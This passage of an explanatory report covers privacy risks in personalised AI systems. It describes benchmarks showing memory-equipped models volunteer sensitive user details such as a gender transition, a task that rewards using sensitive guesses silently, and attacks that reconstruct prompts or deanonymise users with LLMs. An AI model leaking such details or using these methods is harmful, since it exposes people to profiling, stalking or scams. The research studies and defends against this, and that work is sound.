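The Irrelevance test, which uses questions unrelated to the user's interests, comes closest to measuring whether personal details appear in generated text. A language model scored each answer out of 100, with higher scores for more restraint in using those details. GPT-4o mini averaged 99.9 without a memory, 77.6 when it could look up passages from old conversations, and 38.0 with MemU, a memory system that keeps summarised notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 99.6, 69.0 and 25.7 in the same three conditions. The scores without a memory were nearly perfect because the models had no personal details to bring up. The gap between the two kinds of memory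 is more informative. A written user profile is more like MemU's notes than like a set of old passages.

Across all three types, adding a memory lowered scores by between 26% and 61%. Better recall doesn't fully explain the drop. With GPT-4o mini, the note-keeping system Mem0 scored lower on OP-Bench than passage look-up did (46 against 56), even though its recall was far worse on a separate test.

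In *HUSH-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired 2,400 ordinary requests with invented user histories that each contained a marked sensitive disclosure. In one example, a user whose history includes painting, cycling and a gender transition asks for a quiet Saturday plan that will help them "feel like myself again". Suggesting a bike ride is fine, but suggesting that the user reconnect with the LGBTQ community brings back a subject they did not raise in the request.

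The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a model uses earlier information in its answer without being asked to, so a higher score is worse. All four models scored 0.3 or less without access to the history. With access, GPT-5.4-mini scored between 9 and 27, depending on the memory system, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B scored between 51 and 83. When the history held only an ordinary preference, no model scored above 2. When it held sensitive content taken from a different case, GPT-5.4-mini scored 7 and the others scored 37 to 63, so the models also used sensitive material that had nothing to do with the request.

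GPT-5.4 was the main judge, so it may have favoured the smaller model related to it. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, also gave higher scores with memory in every comparison, and human reviewers agreed with the automatic labels on 92% of 600 answers. The personas are fictional and the rule is deliberately strict. The benchmark doesn't establish whether a home city should be grouped with painting or with the gender transition.

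*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested both restraint and useful personalisation. Its 200 synthetic users draw on more than a million anonymised social media events from Meta, and GPT-5.5 filled in their personalities, conversations and private events. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among eight combinations of model and memory. Higher scores are better here.

| Restraint task | What a good system does | Scores |
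|---|---|---|
| General question | Answers without adding unrelated preferences | 75–87% |
| Sensitive event in the history | Helps without mentioning the event | 38–77% |
| Follow-up where personal context is unwelcome | Leaves it out and respects the user's limits | 60–83% |
| Repeated feed recommendations | Moves on to other suitable topics | 60–85% |
| Repeated chat questions | Stops returning to the same preference | 81–98% |

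Gemini 3.5 Flash with the user's full history in its prompt had the lowest score on sensitive events, leaking private information in 37% of cases. When it worked from its own written notes instead, it leaked in about 7%. On the same task, GPT-5.5's average restraint fell from 75% to 71% when it switched to notes, so the effect of a written profile can differ between models.

In another of their tasks, a user who has moved without saying so asks for something local, and a good answer has to use the new city. Seven of the eight combinations scored between 47% and 53%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70%. All the scores match whole numbers out of 30, so there were probably only 30 questions. The histories also include location records, which makes the task easier than inferring a move from reviews.

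### Why models bring up personal details

Hu and colleagues measured some likely causes. They found that memory systems return old entries even when they are unrelated to the question, and that models then give the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, adjusted for length. These results fit the explanation that memory distracts the model, but they don't prove it.

Jiang and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing what the models received. Removing sensitive events from the full history raised restraint by 5.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Adding 40 sensitive posts to the notes lowered it by 2.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while adding 40 ordinary posts changed it by less than one point. So sensitive posts in the prompt cause some of the intrusions, beyond any effect of a longer prompt.

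The models can refrain from using a user's history, at least in simple cases. When Xu and colleagues added one sentence urging restraint to the prompt for one memory system, all four models' scores on HUSH-Bench fell to 0.3 or below. By default, then, most of them tend to use whatever history is available.

Explanations for that default are conjecture. Training may reward visible personalisation, because a person comparing two answers can easily see that one mentions the user's hobby but may not notice that the other tactfully left something out. Tests of memory also usually give credit for using a stored fact. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies trained two otherwise identical models with and without such a reward. Col and Chan suspect that the default forms earlier, when a model first learns from large amounts of text, because brief retraining barely changed the leakage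 rate. The failure of their retraining is weak evidence about the default's origin.

Another idea concerns drafted reviews, which researchers often score by their overlap with what the user really wrote. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. In its usual form it is

score = 2 × length of that sequence / (words in the draft + words in the real review)

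Suppose the invented reviewer wrote, "Handy on the school run and the dumplings are lovely." A draft reading "Quick service and the dumplings are good" shares four words in order with her review and scores 8/17, or 0.47. "Handy on the school run and the dumplings are good" shares nine and scores 0.90. If she had not mentioned the school run, the second draft would have scored lower than the first by a similar margin. The measure therefore gives higher scores to drafts that repeat whatever she usually mentions, including personal remarks.

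No one appears to have tested whether this makes drafts more revealing, and the incentive may be small. In Au and Lin's main comparison, drafts scored 0.110 when the model had only product information and 0.123 when it also had the user's past reviews and other customers' reviews. The scores are also used to compare finished systems, not to train them, though they can still influence which system a company chooses. XRec's model, by contrast, learns directly from reasons condensed from customers' reviews.

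### The case for naming the reason

A reasonable objection is that showing the user an inferred detail is the honest option. If a recommender relies on a guess that someone lives in Leeds, telling her gives her a chance to correct it or complain, which she wouldn't have if the system used the guess silently. Ma and colleagues defend explanations partly on these grounds, as a source of transparency and trust.

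This is a fair criticism of how the benchmarks are scored. HUSH-Bench measures only what an answer openly uses, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that silent profiling needs a separate audit. A model could let someone's gender transition shape the Saturday plan and still score a perfect 0 if the wording showed no trace of it.

PersonaMem-v3 goes further, because an answer that includes "I know you like X" fails one of its checks. In another of its tasks, a system gets credit for serving a motive it has inferred, such as a private worry about health or money, without naming it. Tuning a system for that task would teach it to use sensitive guesses without disclosing them, although blunt statements may well unsettle people.

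The objection is less convincing as a defence of most inferred details in generated text, because they don't explain anything. Examples include a metaphor about tides in Kiribati, a drafted review that mentions the school run, and a restaurant's reply that calls a woman "sir". Even a real explanation is accurate only if it names what led to the recommendation. XRec learns to write the kind of reason a customer might give after a visit, whatever made the recommender choose that place. A sentence about date nights could therefore describe the customer correctly but misstate why the system recommended the place.

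A system can also leave a detail unused. The noodle bar recommendation needs a rough location, since a bar in Exeter would be no use to the reviewer. The system can describe the bar as "close to other places you've reviewed in Leeds", which gives her the evidence without claiming to know where she lives. The recommendation doesn't need her grandmother's nationality, and if the system never uses it, it has nothing to disclose. For details that affect many recommendations, a profile she can open and correct may work better than a reminder in every answer. But if a system does rely on a sensitive guess, the objection holds, and hiding the guess from her is worse than disclosing it in an awkward sentence.

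## Who can learn the detail, and when that violates privacy

A recommendation that mentions "your home in Leeds" shows the reviewer the model's guess about where she lives. Other people and companies may learn it too, sometimes without the model generating any text. Who learns it matters, because a guess that helps a map service suggest a noodle bar could also help an abusive former partner find her.

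### The possible recipients

| Recipient | How the detail reaches them | What could go wrong for the invented reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | It holds the reviews and any written profile | She gets different adverts or prices because of a guess about her family |
| The company that supplies the language model | The prompt, which may contain all eight reviews | A breach at a company she has never dealt with exposes her history |
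| Another person on the account | Recommendations, drafts and chat answers | A former partner who still has the password learns which gym she uses on Fridays |
| Readers of a published text | A review drafted for her, or a business's public reply | Strangers read a remark about her child's school that she didn't write |
| An outsider | Her public reviews, or the system's outputs | A scammer writes to her posing as a friend |

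The platform can always work out the detail, since it has the data. An outside model supplier receives that data only if the platform sends prompts to the supplier's model. Third-party trackers, which few users think about, may also receive it. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a measurement study of AI chat platforms, including ones for education and health, found that some passed conversation titles or prompts to such trackers in readable form. Education platforms leaked the most and health platforms the least, but the health platform that leaked users' email addresses sent them unencrypted. The study did not cover review sites, but a shopping or travel assistant with the same trackers would have the same problem.

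### What the system's outputs give away

An outsider who can't see the reviews or the profile may still learn something from the recommender's output. Before a language model picks its next word, it computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, and those scores contain some information about the prompt. In *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the scores, and tested it on two recommenders, TallRec and CoLLM. They assumed an attacker who could send the recommender many made-up requests, see the resulting scores, and intercept the scores for a real user's request.

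| Recommender and items | Titles recovered from the user's history | Age and gender both recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TallRec, films | 65% | 87% |
| TallRec, books | 35% | 83% |
| CoLLM, films | 51% | 50% |
| CoLLM, books | 26% | 28% |

The 87% measures how well the attack recovered ages and genders that the prompts had already given the recommender in a fixed sentence, not how accurately a model can infer them. If a written profile included a line such as "Parent in Leeds", the city would be in the prompt in much the same way, although nobody has tried to recover a city.

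The attack also depended on favourable conditions. An attack model trained on general text recovered almost no titles, and no ages or genders, so the researchers had to build 1.5 million artificial prompts about films and as many about books. The film prompts already included 96% of the titles in the test. Accuracy fell by 20% to 24% as the number of titles in a prompt rose from three to eleven, and a prompt with dozens of full reviews would be far longer. Outsiders would also have no scores to work from if the service returned only a ranked list.

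Ranked lists reveal much less. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, predicted the gender, age group and occupation of MovieLens users from the 20 films a recommender suggested to each user. They report a best accuracy of 76.4% for gender, 46.5% for age group and 21.4% for occupation. The table compares these figures with the accuracy of an outsider who sees only the lists and the attributes of some other users, and with the share of MovieLens users who have the most common value of each attribute.

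| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Outsider with lists only | Analyst with most users' viewing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | About 72% | 71% | 76% |
| Age group | About 35% | 35% | 47% |
| Occupation | About 13% | 13% | 21% |

The outsider did no better than someone who guessed "male, 25 to 34, student" for everybody. Extra material, such as film titles and the viewing histories of up to 90% of users, improved the guesses, but an ordinary outsider wouldn't have it. Lists of local businesses would probably reveal a user's city much more easily, because a page of noodle bars in Leeds suggests that the user lives there.

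An assistant that acts for its user may give away more, because an outsider can deal with it repeatedly. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is someone the assistant is supposed to deal with, such as a collaborator or a service provider. The attacker makes ordinary requests and watches how the assistant makes choices that the requests left open. If an assistant keeps choosing vegetarian food when nobody has mentioned diet, it probably has stored information that the user is vegetarian. The researchers count a detail as recovered only if it matches the hidden information and the attacker can point to the choice that revealed it, which excludes lucky guesses.

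Across four benchmarks, their method scored more than six times as high as the best competing attack, but that ratio doesn't measure what share of a user's details an attacker would recover. The competing attacks mostly try to extract stored text, so they were bound to do badly when they couldn't reach any. Still, the method also worked on three commercial memory services, which undermines the idea that compressing a history into a profile makes it private. A useful profile has to affect the assistant's behavior, which other people can see.

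### What public reviews give away

Anyone can read public reviews, so an outsider can infer personal details from them without access to the recommender. Gong and Liu proposed ways to infer social network users' locations, occupations and interests from public information, and noted that earlier attacks relied on either a person's friends or their behaviour, such as the apps they had reviewed. Reviews can also reveal which accounts belong to the same person, who that person's friends are and, in some cases, their name.

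Linking accounts is surprisingly easy. *Exploring Linkablility of Community Reviewing* (2011) used 1,076,850 Yelp reviews by 1,997 people, each of whom had written at least 330. The researchers set aside up to 60 reviews from each person, treated them as anonymous, and tried to match them to their author using the rest. Their best method just counted how often each pair of letters occurred.

| Anonymous reviews available | Matched to the right author |
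|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 5 | 62.9% |
| 10 | 87.5% |
| 20 | 97.1% |
| 60 | 99.6% |

A random guess would be right 0.05% of the time. The researchers had expected letter counts to be about the same for everyone writing in English, and had planned to use them only as a baseline. Some of the signal may come from the names of places and dishes a person keeps writing about, rather than from style. The test also made matching easier, because the true author was always among the 1,997 candidates and had left hundreds of other reviews on the same site. The invented reviewer has written eight in total. For prolific reviewers, though, a second account under another name offers little protection against someone who suspects that both accounts belong to the same person.

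Friendships are harder to recover, and the published success rates have to be read alongside the rates of false matches. *When Behavioral Data Betray Users*, by Yan Leng and colleagues, studied Yelp users in Pennsylvania and Louisiana, because Yelp publishes both reviews and friend lists. The researchers used the reviews to guess who was friends with whom, then checked the guesses against the lists. The main clue was review length, because reviewers tend to adjust to their friends, writing longer or shorter reviews when a friend writes longer ones. According to *Online Reviews Risk Cyberattacks*, the McCombs School of Business's account of the study, it covered 4,299 reviewers, and the method found 49% of friendships while wrongly flagging 10% of the pairs who weren't friends. When allowed to flag 20% of those pairs, it found 63% of friendships.

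Most pairs of users aren't friends, which makes a 10% error rate very costly. Leng, in *Diagnosing and Protecting Against Social-Interaction Leakage*, the paper's appendix, counts 20,332 friendships among 2,234 Pennsylvania users. That leaves about 2.47 million pairs who are not friends. If the 49% rate holds there,

correct flags = 0.49 × 20,332 ≈ 10,000

false flags = 0.10 × 2,470,000 ≈ 247,000

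Only about 4% of the flagged pairs would be friends. A scammer would do better by starting with the most confident guesses. The researchers used that kind of ranking to estimate the profit from phishing (sending a message that appears to come from a friend). They estimated a return of 109% on a campaign of 500 messages and 1,098% on one of 10,000. They sent no messages and calculated these returns from assumed costs and success rates.

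Putting a name to an account is the most serious of the three. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, summarised each person's posts, and gave the summary to a language model that could search the web. The model named 226 people correctly (67%) and mostly declined to answer for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

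Lermen and colleagues linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, with their method set so strictly that 99% of its matches were right. They acknowledge that their test profiles are easier to identify than most. The Hacker News users had published their LinkedIn pages, so they weren't trying to hide, and people who often discuss their work are easier to identify than people who review restaurants. The researchers' attempt to match the same person's accounts across Reddit's film communities is a closer comparison with reviews. At the same strictness, the method found 2.8% of the people in that test, and an older method found none.

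Someone who already knows a little about a person can do much better. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a famous attack on the film ratings that Netflix once released without names. The attacker knew a few of a person's ratings, with the stars sometimes off by one and the dates off by up to three weeks, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous records. With only two known ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Claude 4.5 and 56.0% to 60.2% for the original method. Two ratings would reveal far less in the real dataset, which had nearly half a million people. A friend who knows that the invented reviewer stayed at two particular Lisbon hotels in the same week could probably find her account from that alone.

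A model can identify someone without anyone intending it to. In a separate set of artificial cases, Ko and colleagues gave models an ordinary analysis task that didn't ask for anyone's identity, and Claude 4.5 still linked the anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20. An employee who asks an assistant to summarise customer comments could therefore get a name back.

### Whether inference from public reviews can violate privacy

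The invented reviewer chose to post every one of her reviews publicly. There is nevertheless an argument that inferring things from them can violate her privacy:

1. She shared each review for a particular purpose, which was to tell other customers about a business.
2. Together, the reviews reveal a fact that none of them states.
3. That fact reaches people or serves uses that she did not expect.
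4. Privacy is violated when information flows against the norms of the setting in which someone shared it.

The fourth premise is the central claim of contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a specialist can properly receive a patient's diagnosis in confidence, but passing the same diagnosis on to the patient's employer would break the norms of medicine.

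The first premise, about purpose, is too strong. People also review to complain, to build a reputation or to get better suggestions, and Google tells Maps users that their reviews personalise its answers. A more serious problem is that writers can't normally control what readers conclude from published work. If a neighbour reads the café review and guesses which school the reviewer's child attends, the neighbour hasn't broken any promise.

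But contextual integrity depends on what a site's users generally think they are exchanging, not on her private motives. On a review site, that is mostly information about businesses. The argument needs only the weaker claim that she posted the reviews as information about businesses. This is true of her comment about the dry cleaner losing a button, but less true of "I'm here every Friday", where she volunteered something about herself.

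The reviews already contain the fact, and a patient person could work it out, but a model can do so for a few cents a person. Lermen and colleagues argue that this low cost is the important change. Pseudonymous accounts were fairly safe because identifying their owners took too much effort. Under contextual integrity, the change matters if the norms developed when that effort was required. People accept that a stranger may read their reviews partly because so few strangers will read all of them.

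The premise is weakest for her home city, the detail that systems can infer most easily. Five of the eight listings are in Leeds, so anyone who opens her page can see roughly where she lives, and saying that a model reveals it is an exaggeration. Working out that she has Polish family, or the address where she can be found on Fridays, requires combining more details. The premise also fails when the guess is wrong, because it then misdescribes her rather than exposing her.

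**Unexpected recipients.** In most real cases, whether an inference violates privacy depends on who receives the detail. Few people would object if a map service used a guess at their rough location to suggest a nearby noodle bar, but they might if it sold the guess to an advertiser. Sometimes no one receives the detail, such as when an engineer could extract "Leeds" from a user's embedding but no one does. Contextual integrity is a theory about flows of information, so its implications are less clear for a guess that never leaves the company's servers. One reply is that the inference is itself a flow, because the company now has information about the user that she never gave it. That seems right for a guess about her ethnicity but rather strained for a guess about her city.

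Her expectations are also a poor test if taken literally. A company could pass it by announcing that it profiles everyone, and no practice would count as violating the privacy of people who already expect the worst. Norms are a better standard, because a practice can break them even when everybody expects it. But someone has to say what the norms of a review site are, and people may disagree.

With those repairs, the argument is strong when an outsider learns the Friday routine or a landlord learns that her family is Polish, but it fails when the map service uses "Leeds" to sort restaurants. The case where advertisers buy the name of her home city is contested, and there it helps to know what people say when they see inferences about themselves.

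### How people judge inferences about themselves

People seem to be more curious than upset when they see what a model infers about them. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their own chat histories and showed them the messages behind each one. Each person rated about twelve conclusions, half of which they had picked as standing out and half of which the tool had scored as most sensitive. Across the 215 ratings, comfort averaged 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. Interest was the strongest emotion, at 4.3, and being upset averaged 1.7.

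Some people reacted more sharply than the average suggests, and 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. People were least comfortable with the 23 conclusions they found both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.7 for comfort, compared with 3.2 for the 12 they found intrusive but unsurprising. Monteiro and colleagues call the combination of intrusive and surprising the "creepy corner". In these cases, people objected less to what the system had inferred than to how it could possibly have done so.

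Participants thought the system had no use for 23 of the 166 conclusions they rated as accurate. Some said they used ChatGPT for work and didn't want it to remember family matters. Others objected to conclusions drawn from something they had pasted in, or from what another person had typed on a shared account. These complaints fit the first premise of the argument fairly well, because people judged a conclusion by why the material behind it was in the chat.

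Comfort varied most with who used a conclusion and for what. It averaged 3.75 when the AI platform used the conclusion to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the person. Each question paired a recipient with a use, so the study can't separate their effects. People were also less willing to share conclusions about their relationships than about their interests.

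The participants were 18 Americans, mostly young, who knew AI well and had typed their messages privately to a company they had chosen. Someone who posts on a public site may be less bothered because they expect strangers to read what they write, or more bothered because they had no idea that anyone was building a profile.

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found more reluctance. In the study, 465 people in the United States installed an app that read their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos, and open models from Meta produced five inferences about each person. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and another 16.7% as somewhat accurate. About a quarter of the inferences concerned location. Many inferences were far more sensitive than a home city, including one that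 correctly named a participant's ADHD medication.

People were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. One person whose income the system had overestimated worried about what a tax authority or a burglar would do if they believed the estimate. When people objected to an accurate inference, they usually said that the subject was sensitive.

After seeing the results, people reported feeling less comfortable giving apps access to their data. 52% wrote that they would change how they grant permissions, and 28% said they wouldn't. We should treat the 52% cautiously because the study had no comparison group and asked about intentions rather than checking behaviour. Radway and colleagues also accept that participants may have exaggerated to please them. About half of the eligible people they recruited never took part, and they may have been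 the people who care most about privacy.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since in both, people disliked being misdescribed and minded sensitive subjects more than ordinary ones. Neither study used reviews. Judging by their results, "lives in Leeds" would bother few people if the map service kept it, but a correct guess about the reviewer's family, drawn from one Polish word, has a good chance of seeming creepy.

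### The law in December 2026

**European Union.** The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam candidate's script, the EU's Court of Justice held that this phrase covers opinions and assessments as well as objective facts, provided they relate to the person. The GDPR's definition of profiling also expressly includes predicting someone's "location or movements". A written profile that guesses a reviewer's home city is therefore personal data even if the guess is wrong.

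The company needs a legal basis for making the guess, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. The person can ask for a copy of it, have a mistake corrected, and object to some uses, including any use for direct marketing. These duties apply even when the reviews are public. But the regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, so it does little to protect someone whose former partner reads their account.

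Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, which include data revealing ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. A home city is not on the list, but the inference "probably from a Polish family" very likely is covered, even though the reviewer never stated her ethnicity. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), about a Lithuanian rule that put the names of officials' partners online, the Court held that the strict rules cover data that reveals sexual orientation only indirectly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that they apply regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was looking for it.

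There is a narrow exception for sensitive data that a person has manifestly made public. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), a man had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The Court held that this did not allow Meta to combine other data about his orientation to target adverts at him. The reasoning is close to the argument from contextual integrity, since one public statement did not permit a company to use all the related data it could gather.

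The GDPR covers pseudonymous reviews only if someone could identify the reviewer by means reasonably likely to be used, taking account of cost and time. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that the same data can be personal for the company that holds the key to a pseudonym but not for a recipient that doesn't. If putting a name to an account costs a few dollars, as Lermen and colleagues' result suggests, it is harder for a recipient to maintain that the data is anonymous.

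The Digital Omnibus has two parts. The part that took effect on July 27, 2026 amended the AI Act, mainly by postponing duties for high-risk AI systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not change the GDPR's definition of personal data. The other part, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR. It would state in the definition that information is not personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, and would make it easier to rely on legitimate interests when developing AI. A leaked draft would also have limited the special categories to data that reveals a sensitive trait directly, which would have excluded most inferences, but the Commission left that out of the published version. This section describes the GDPR without the proposed changes.

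The invented reviewer lives in Leeds, so the UK's version of the GDPR protects her. Its main definitions are the same as the EU's. UK courts may take account of EU Court rulings made after the end of 2020 but don't have to follow them, and those rulings include every case above except *Nowak*.

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when they are drawn from other listed information "to create a profile about a consumer" that reflects matters such as preferences, characteristics and behaviour. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business what it holds about them are entitled to see the inferences it generated internally. The business doesn't have to reveal its method if that is a trade secret.

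Public reviews complicate this because the Act doesn't count information that a consumer has made available to the general public as personal information. In the attorney general's opinion, the Act can still cover an inference drawn from public information. That opinion is influential but doesn't bind courts, and it predates the amendments that widened the exception for public information. The right to deletion is narrower than the right to know because it covers only information that the business collected from the consumer, and a business could argue that it didn't collect its inferences from anyone. The right to correct inaccurate information isn't limited to information collected from the consumer.

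California also gives extra protection to sensitive personal information, which includes a consumer's ethnic origin and "precise geolocation". Precise geolocation data must come from a device and locate the person within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet. A home city inferred from reviews usually meets neither requirement. The circle covers about 1 square kilometre, whereas the Leeds local authority area covers roughly 550.

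The gym's address and the reviewer's remark about her Friday routine locate her far more exactly than the circle does, and would be more useful to someone who wanted to find her. But this information would probably not count as precise geolocation either, because it comes from a sentence she wrote and a business listing rather than from a device, whereas a phone's record of the same visits would count.

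## Protections and what they cost

The legal rights described above mostly help people after a company has made an inference about them. Technical protections are designed to prevent the inference, keep some recipients from seeing it, or stop it from affecting what the user sees. They can change the text before a model reads it, control where the data goes, alter the model, or check the output.

Researchers have rarely tested how well these protections hide a user's location, and the clearest results come from tests of rewriting text. Adding noise to place histories is meant to protect location, but the main test below measured the downsides of the noise, not how well it hides a home. Most of the other tests cover health, gender, race or age, or combine location with several other attributes in one average. No one appears to have tested any protection on real review histories from people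 with known home cities, so we can only reason about what each would do for the invented reviewer.

### Rewriting the text

Yan and colleagues' defence rewrites a text in several rounds before its author posts it. In each round, a small model reads the text along with a question about one attribute, and the program lists the words that receive most of the model's attention. A larger model then guesses the attribute and writes out its reasoning. The same model rewrites the text, using the word list and the reasoning to decide which clues to remove or blur.

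Rewriting the texts cut Llama 2 13B's correct guesses of location from 73.6% to 6.9%, and of birthplace from 84% to 15%. It helped less with attributes that have only a few possible values. Correct guesses of gender fell from 79% to 53%, which is close to chance, and of income only from 51% to 41%. Stronger attackers recovered more from the rewritten texts. Across all attributes, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed correctly 68% to 71% of the time on the originals and 24% to 42% on the rewritten versions. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, an AI judge scored the results 87 out of 100 for keeping the meaning, reading well and inventing nothing.

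Yan and colleagues also tried leaving the text unchanged and adding a suffix, found by trial and error, that makes the attacking model decline to answer. This reduced location guesses by Llama 2 13B to zero. An attacker who guessed at random after each refusal would still be right 13% to 18% of the time across all attributes. The search for a suffix requires the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which the researchers could get only from open models. An attacker can also delete the suffix.

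In Shen and colleagues' method, a language model infers the writer's purpose, lists the clues to each personal attribute, and sets a limit on how much of each attribute may remain. It keeps or generalises the clues that the purpose needs and removes the others. The table compares this method with four others on the two sets of Reddit-style comments. Text quality, which has a maximum of 1, combines readability, meaning, invented content and overlap with the original wording.

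| Method | Location guessed, PersonalReddit | Location guessed, SynthPAI | Text quality, PersonalReddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Plain paraphrasing | 56% | 36% | 0.63 |
| Masking names (Microsoft Azure) | 10% | 10% | 0.83 |
| Rewriting guided by an attacker's guesses | 16% | 0% | 0.79 |
| Rewriting that weighs privacy against usefulness | 5% | 14% | 0.84 |
| Keeping only what the purpose needs | 10% | 14% | 0.92 |

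Plain paraphrasing hardly protected anyone. Masking names hid location about as well as the new method but made the text much harder to read. That is surprising, because Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 could still get about 55% of locations right after masking. Masking probably works well only when most of the clues are names.

Shen and colleagues report a combined score that works out as

score = text quality − (correct guesses after rewriting / correct guesses before)

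On PersonalReddit, the newer method scored 0.38 and the next best, rewriting guided by an attacker's guesses, scored 0.23. Nearly all of that lead comes from text quality. The share of correct guesses across all attributes was almost the same for both methods, at 35% and 37%. On SynthPAI, the older method protected people better.

### Why deleting "Leeds" is not enough

A program that deleted "Leeds" from the invented reviewer's text would change nothing, because she never wrote the word. A program that looked for clues to her city and rewrote them would do more to protect her.

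| What she wrote | After rewriting | Clues that remain |
|---|---|---|
| "Handy on the school run. The dumplings are nearly as good as my babcia's." | "Easy to get to. The dumplings taste home-made." | The café's address |
| "I'm here every Friday. The showers could be warmer." | "I come often. The showers could be warmer." | The gym's address |
| "Fitted me in the same day when a filling came out." | "They saw me the same day for an emergency." | The dentist's address |

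The rewriting removes the sign that she has Polish family and the day when someone could find her at the gym. It also removes the mention of the school run, which was the only good evidence that she lives in Leeds rather than commutes there from Bradford.

But five of her eight reviews are still of businesses in Leeds, and Rocha's simple vote on Foursquare needed only the places, not the text. Deleting the city from the listings would not help much, since anyone can look up a dental practice by name. Deleting the names too would leave a recommender with little information about where she had been or what she had liked.

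Who rewrites the review also matters. If a parent rewrites her review before posting it, other parents lose the useful remark about the school run. If the site rewrites only the copy it sends to a language model, the original stays public. If an outside model such as GPT-4o does the rewriting, its supplier receives the original. Since a public review can stay online for years, an attacker can later analyze it with a better model than the ones in these tests.

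The effect on recommendations is uncertain because both studies scored the text rather than recommendations made from it. Earlier results point in different directions: Tsai and colleagues studied leaving out review text, and Stax and colleagues studied "mindless mentions".

### What people can do by themselves

Most people have no such rewriter and would have to spot the clues themselves. For *Beyond PII*, researchers at the University of Chicago and Google asked 240 people in the United States to try. Each person saw four short comments from a set of 32 taken from SynthPAI, and each comment revealed one of eight attributes. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute. The researchers then told them which one the comment revealed, asked how concerned they were, and had them rewrite the comment so that a model could not infer it.

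The participants did only a little better than chance at predicting the inference. One of the study's scores gives equal weight to spotting the right attribute and ruling out the other seven, so someone who answered "likely" to everything or "unlikely" to everything would score 0.5. Nearly half the participants were concerned once they saw the inference, and their concern varied little between attributes.

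Only 28% of the participants' rewrites stopped the model from inferring the attribute. ChatGPT did better when given the same comment and target. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information in a message for the user to remove, did worse than the participants, which fits its focus on explicit details. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective, as in Shen and colleagues' test. Generalizing a detail or making it ambiguous worked better. For the invented reviewer, the paraphrase "these dumplings almost match my babcia's" would keep the Polish word, and writing "my gran's" instead would remove it.

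The test was easier than real life in that participants knew which attribute to hide. They were also well educated (74% had at least a four-year degree), and 78% used chatbots at least a few times a week. But they were editing a stranger's comment, and people may be better at spotting revealing details in their own writing.

### Sending fewer reviews

A recommender can also leave some reviews out of the prompt. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, trained a small program to choose which of a user's past records a language model receives. It starts with none and, at each step, either adds a record or stops. The training favours choices with a high value of

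value = improvement in the output + β × personal benefit − λ × length added to the prompt

Personal benefit is how much more a record helps than a similar record from a different user. The weight β sets how much that benefit counts, and λ sets how much the extra length counts.

On six tasks, including predicting a shopper's star ratings, this method did better than eight others. It used an average of 510 tokens of history, against 905 for the next best. Its rating predictions were off by 0.269 stars on average, compared with 0.282 for the best competitor. When the researchers made the program add three records beyond its own stopping point, the result got worse in 36% of cases and better in 10%. Sending less of someone's history can therefore improve both the output and their privacy.

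Another of their tests suggests that someone else's records can provide much of the benefit of a user's history. When they replaced a user's whole profile with another person's records, overall quality fell by only 2 points out of 100. A system could perhaps get that part of the benefit from volunteers' records. But the profile's effect on the probability the model assigned to the user's real answer fell by nearly 90%, so the user's own records matter for imitating that user.

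The method is designed to produce a short prompt, which is not always the least revealing one. If the invented reviewer asked for a noodle bar, the program would probably choose her reviews of the café and the curry house. That would leave out the dentist and the dry cleaner, the strongest clues in the earlier calculation, but include the school run and her babcia. A company could replace the length term with a measure of how well a model can guess her home from the chosen records. The program would still have to search her whole history to choose them, so this would protect her from the model's supplier but not from the site.

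### Keeping personal data on the user's device

Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, describe a way to personalise text without sending the profile to the company that runs the large model. The large model sees only the user's question and drafts ten tokens of an answer. A small model on the user's device, which can read the profile, checks each token in turn. It accepts a token if

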